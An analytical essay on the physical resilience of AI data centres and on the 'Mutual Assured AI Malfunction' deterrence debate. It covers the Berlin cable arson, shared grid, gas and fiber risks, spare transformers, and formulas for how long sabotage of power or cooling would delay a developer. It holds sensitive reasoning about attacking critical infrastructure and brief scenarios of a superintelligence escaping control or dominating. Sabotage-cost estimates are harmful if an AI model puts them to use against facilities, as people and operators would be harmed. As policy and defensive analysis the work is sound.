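The operator knew about the problem and had changed its planning rules several years earlier to separate or stagger its main cables whenever it replaced them. Work to separate the cables at this crossing was half finished when the attack came, according to *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, June 2026), the report of a commission set up by the mayor.

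A far-left group claimed responsibility in a letter that the authorities considered authentic (Frymark, 2026, *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*). A later statement in the group's name disowned the attack. By July, investigators had reportedly identified suspects (Mandurino, 2026, *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*).

Organizations also depended on the same emergency supplies. Broemme and colleagues found shortages of both generators and fuel. At first every organization found its own fuel, and later the army helped. One clinic's 1,800 liters of diesel lasted about 20 hours. Two data centers in the same city might have separate generators but still wait for the same fuel trucks.

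A second cable fire in Berlin, on 5 October, cut off 19 business customers for 106 minutes. A letter claiming responsibility said the targets were technology companies whose products have military uses, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026* (2026). AI companies could attract similar attackers.

### What else can distant sites share?

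Separating sites by a few miles would have been enough to avoid some of the effects of the Berlin fire, but a power grid can fail across a much larger area. In April 2025 a blackout hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, so two data centers at opposite ends of Spain would both have lost grid power. Three large grids (the East, the West and Texas) serve most of the United States, and sites on different grids are the least likely to lose power together.

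Sites on different grids can still run short of gas together if they depend on the same pipeline or gas fields. The 2021 Texas freeze cut gas production across the state, so two off-grid campuses there could have run short of fuel at the same time. A training run that spans several sites also depends on the fiber between them. Two network companies may rent space in the same trench, so a company that buys from both needs to see maps of the physical routes to check that they are separate.

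Even a small shared risk weakens the case for a second site, just as it weakens the case for a second identical controller. If each of two sites has a 2% chance of a long outage each year, and 10% of outages have a shared cause, the chance of losing both in the same year is about 0.23% under the beta-factor model, compared with 0.04% if the outages were independent.

Separate routes may not protect against a deliberate attacker, who can strike two places at once. In October 2022 someone cut two fiber cables that were meant to back each other up, in different parts of Germany, and trains across the north stopped for about three hours. A third route would give some protection, as would running work that can continue for a while without the link.

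Companies often save money by sharing spare transformers among sites. One spare for five sites works well for ordinary breakdowns, which rarely happen together, but an attack on all five could leave four of them waiting for new transformers. If a spare costs $20 million, as guessed earlier, giving every site its own would cost $80 million more, about 0.2% of the cost of five 250 MW sites.

### The price of more sites

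Each site needs its own substation, and the number of transformers depends on their size. A 250 MW site at a power factor of 0.95 places a load of 263 MVA on its transformers.

| Design | Transformers per site | Total transformers |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 GW campus, 300 MVA units | 4 + 1 spare | 5 |
| Five 250 MW sites, 300 MVA units | 1 + 1 spare | 10 |
| Five 250 MW sites, 90 MVA units | 3 + 1 spare | 20 |

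The second design needs twice as many large power transformers as the single campus, and the wait for one already averages about 128 weeks. The third needs more transformers but no large ones, so replacements are easier to build and move. The owner could also give each site a single 300 MVA transformer and rely on the other four sites if it failed. That would require only five transformers in total, but each failure would idle about $5 billion of servers because the site had no spare, which would cost $20 million.

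Five 250 MW sites also have more fence to watch than the single campus, 2.5 times as much if all the sites are square and their area is proportional to their power. If each site needs as many guard posts as the campus did, then at ten posts per site and $1 million a year per post, guards cost $50 million a year instead of $10 million, which is affordable. Each site that holds a copy of the model is also another place where a spy could steal it.

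Smaller sites are easier to supply. Epoch AI found existing American gas plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, though it doubts that these plants could supply all of it to data centers. Utilities also prefer smaller loads, because they can find other customers more easily if a data center closes. However, American grid connections for loads of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, so five 250 MW sites would face that wait, while ten 111 MW sites might avoid it.

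Cooling gets easier as well. At its normal load of 200 MW, each of the five sites would evaporate about 7,000 cubic meters of water a day, while a single site would evaporate 35,000 from one city's supply. The outdoor coolers would also be spread over five places.

Epoch AI also lists drawbacks to using several sites: more complicated software, more links that can fail, and permits from many different authorities. It expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can't get enough power in one place, and to split the work among several sites once they need more than about 10 GW. The UAE is considering a similar split for security reasons. A company that will need a second site anyway can put it on a different grid, with different gas and fiber routes, at much lower cost than moving those connections later.

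## How much would sabotage of power or cooling delay a rival's AI work?

Sabotage of the power or cooling at one large data center would probably delay a big AI developer by weeks, because most of its computers would be elsewhere. A delay of a year or more would require both damage to a large part of its computing at once and very slow repairs. The length of the delay matters to governments as well as owners, because one widely discussed theory holds that the threat of sabotage could stop any country from using AI to dominate the others.

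### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this theory for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that controlled the only superintelligence might be able to dominate all others, perhaps even by disarming their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Both outcomes would harm rivals, so they would rather disable a project to build superintelligence than wait. A government that expects this has much less reason to start such a project.

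"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper lists possible measures in order of escalation: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, physical strikes, and threats to things unrelated to AI. It considers physical strikes probably unnecessary. The standoff is meant to buy time for inspections and agreements, not to last for decades.

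The theory does not depend entirely on power and cooling, because insiders and hackers could still damage the models themselves. To the extent that it does, it needs five premises:

| Premise | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| A rival can damage the equipment | Better for cooling, which needs open air, than for sheltered or buried transformers |
| The damage stops the computers | Only if it exceeds the spare capacity |
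| Repairs take a long time | Yes for large transformers without a spare; less so for most cooling equipment |
| The developer cannot continue elsewhere | Yes for a developer with one campus; less so with each additional site |
| The owner cannot add protection without losing its lead | Yes for burying a whole campus; no for spares and simple barriers |

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the last premise by noting that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Based on the earlier estimates, burying the substation and the last few miles of cable would account for very little of that spending, so most of the extra cost would have to come from the halls and their cooling.

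### Could a rival tell when to act?

AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could approach superintelligence without ever giving its rivals a clear moment to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly objects that reliable observation is harder than the theory assumes.

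*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. It also points out that the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help is a usable red line. They expect such a project to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also think a red line can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested that threshold by shutting down the American grid.

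Recent evidence suggests that detection is harder than this reply assumes. METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to the developer Anthropic when it measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgment without that access. Satellite images can show a gigawatt campus, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

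MIRI would therefore prefer a red line based on chip factories or on how much computing a country concentrates in its data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, though such a red line would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a victim could always identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this does not matter, because the aim is to stop a project, not to punish anyone. Their answer works for an attacker who only wants a delay, but one who wants the other side to back down has to show that the damage was deliberate. Covert damage to a cooling plant could look like the human error that stopped trading at CME.

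### The risk of war

Sabotage meant to prevent a war could start one. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than war.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the policy institute RAND, doubts the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless research. They think war becomes more likely if a rival's AI is clearly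 improving itself rapidly.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, because rivals would be tempted to attack even if nobody had written about MAIM. They believe an agreed escalation ladder makes the race safer, because rivals can use small measures as a warning before anyone takes large ones.

A simple model gives some support to the first part of that reply. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. In the one-round version, the United States and China sabotage each other. This result depends on the assumed payoffs, so it is a reason to take the danger seriously but does not predict what the two countries will do.

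Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world saw missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale." Since then, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all attacked data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Ukraine also hit one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. It also reports that Iran's security chief has threatened more attacks if fighting resumes. The taboo is weaker than it seemed. But these attacks happened during wars that had other causes, so they are poor evidence of what the United States or China would do in peacetime.

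### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

MIRI's most practical objection to sabotage is that it mainly causes delays. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects, and AI progress continues at a slower pace. The essay's author had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage halted progress. This is weak evidence because exercises depend on their designers' assumptions, but it is consistent with owners' ability to repair equipment and move work to other sites.

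Sabotage may also become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that any deterrence regime is likely to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. If a dangerous project eventually needs less computing, it will also need less outdoor equipment.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a determined country. They think it would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money and time on protection that it could have spent on research.

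In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney assumes that the United States is in the lead and gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These probabilities are personal judgments, and he notes that China's willingness to attack depends partly on how it expects the United States to respond.

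### The Gladstone estimate

The best-known estimate of how cheaply an attacker could cause a long delay comes from Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. They concluded in their report that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

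The estimate rests mainly on two interviews. A special forces operator said that destroying a key component would cost under $20,000, and the site's security lead gave the repair time as "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris responsibly redacted the component and the method, so outsiders cannot check either answer. They also published no test or engineering analysis to support the two figures.

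Six months is believable because the published waits for much of a data center's heavy equipment are at least that long. The cost is less believable as an estimate for the whole operation, because the operator assumed that the attackers had all the necessary parts, and the figure probably leaves out the cost of training people and getting them to the site. It is also unclear whether the facility had spare equipment that could have kept some of its computers running.

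The report's details make the problem look more manageable than its headline estimate does. The report cites one operator's view that "simple and cheap add-ons" would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. It also says that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for replacements. The headline estimate therefore applies to a site that lacks simple protection and whose owner has no priority for replacement parts.

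### Calculating the delay

The delay depends on how much of a developer's computing is at the damaged site and how long the repairs take:

delay = share of the developer's computing × repair time

If a site with 20% of a developer's computing power closes for six months, the developer loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of a year's total computing, which puts it 5.2 weeks behind. The table gives the delay in weeks for other cases.

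| Share of computing lost | 9-week repair | 26-week repair | 52-week repair | 128-week repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 13 | 26 | 64 |
| 100% | 9 | 26 | 52 | 128 |

Installing a matching spare transformer takes nine weeks by the earlier estimate, while the average wait for a new one is 128 weeks. The priority an owner can get for repairs therefore matters as much as the size of the site. Losing a fifth of its computing would delay a developer by about six months, Delaney's threshold, only if repairs took two and a half years. With a matching spare ready, the same loss would delay it by less than two weeks.

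The formula can also be applied to the $2 billion facility in the Gladstone estimate. At Epoch AI's prices, that sum buys about 53 MW of IT power if it includes the servers, or 167 MW if it covers only the buildings, land and utility works. For a developer with 2 GW of IT power, that is 3 to 8% of its computing, so closing the facility for six months would set the developer back by 5 to 15 days. That is a very large effect for a $30,000 attack, but the delay is too short to decide a race.

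A developer with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere can often avoid even this delay to its most important work by pausing less urgent work, as in the earlier five-site example.

Growth in computing also shortens the delay, because the developer can make up lost work in less time. If its total computing doubles every ten months, as the record for a single site has, the delay of 5.2 weeks shrinks to about 3.4 weeks by the time the site reopens and 2.3 weeks half a year later.

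The formula sometimes gives too low a figure. If attackers exploited a flaw in the controls, the owner might shut down other sites with the same controls until engineers had checked them. A developer with a single campus, or one whose sites all depend on the same power line, could lose all its computing capacity at once.

### What is a few weeks worth?

AI is improving so quickly that even a short delay has a noticeable effect. METR measures progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. A developer that falls behind by some number of months therefore has a horizon shorter by this factor:

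factor = 2^(delay in months ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Factor | Horizon if it would have been 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 weeks | 1.08 | 25 hours |
| 5.2 weeks | 1.26 | 21 hours |
| 26 weeks | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 52 weeks | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The 27-hour figure is the longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model. The table assumes that a developer's progress stops completely during the delay. The true effect may be smaller, because the developer's researchers keep their ideas and data when a cooling plant fails. The time horizon also doesn't measure military power.

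However, as AI systems do more of the research, losing computers also reduces the labor available for research. Mowshowitz reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is now twice as fast as before October 2025, each week of delay loses about twice as much progress as it would have then.

A delay matters more to a rival when it is large compared with the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A delay of 5.2 weeks would remove a fifth of a six-month lead, or two-fifths of a three-month one. Sabotage therefore makes the most difference in a close race, where the country behind would normally have less reason to fear domination. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a small lead could become overwhelming once AI research ran without people.

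### Does hardening make a rivalry safer?

In the Cold War, each side knew that it could not escape retaliation by striking first. Mazarr thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses this logic by keeping everyone open to a first strike. He would have the United States harden, hide and disperse its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack anyone else's. If an attack would delay a rival by only a few weeks, leaders have less reason to order one in a crisis and less to fear from waiting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar case for strengthening the AI industry so that conflict does not disrupt its progress.

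Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want an understanding that nobody will fortify giant data centers. Their precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. If the leader's campus were invulnerable, rivals would lose a way to restrain the leader without a wider war. They might also attack the campus while it was still being built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and sabotage them.

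The Cold War doesn't settle the dispute, because the effect of protection depended on what was protected. Protecting missiles discouraged a first strike by preserving a country's ability to retaliate, while protecting cities could make a country more willing to strike first. Data centers don't fit clearly into either case, because one that mostly serves businesses is reasonable to protect but could also produce a decisive weapon.

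The disagreement therefore depends on how suddenly AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single campus is worth a war. If he is right, a country loses little by giving up the option of sabotage. A time horizon that grows tenfold in a year makes a slow transition less likely, but his view remains plausible because steady doubling is not a sudden leap.

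The two camps may disagree less about modest protection than about heavy fortification. Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A cheap barrier that stops a $20,000 attack would keep out criminals and terrorists but leave a major power with plenty of options. Spare transformers are a harder case because, although they look harmless, they cut the delay in the example above from 25.6 weeks to 1.8. A government that relied on the threat of sabotage would therefore have reason to dislike them.

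Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to build data centers in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. Delaney advises people who would rather see the United States race ahead to harden sites in advance and prepare to train across several of them. Private owners have their own reasons to harden their sites and prepare to train across several, since these measures also protect them from accidents and vandals. They are unlikely to leave a $30 billion campus exposed for the sake of international stability unless a government requires it.
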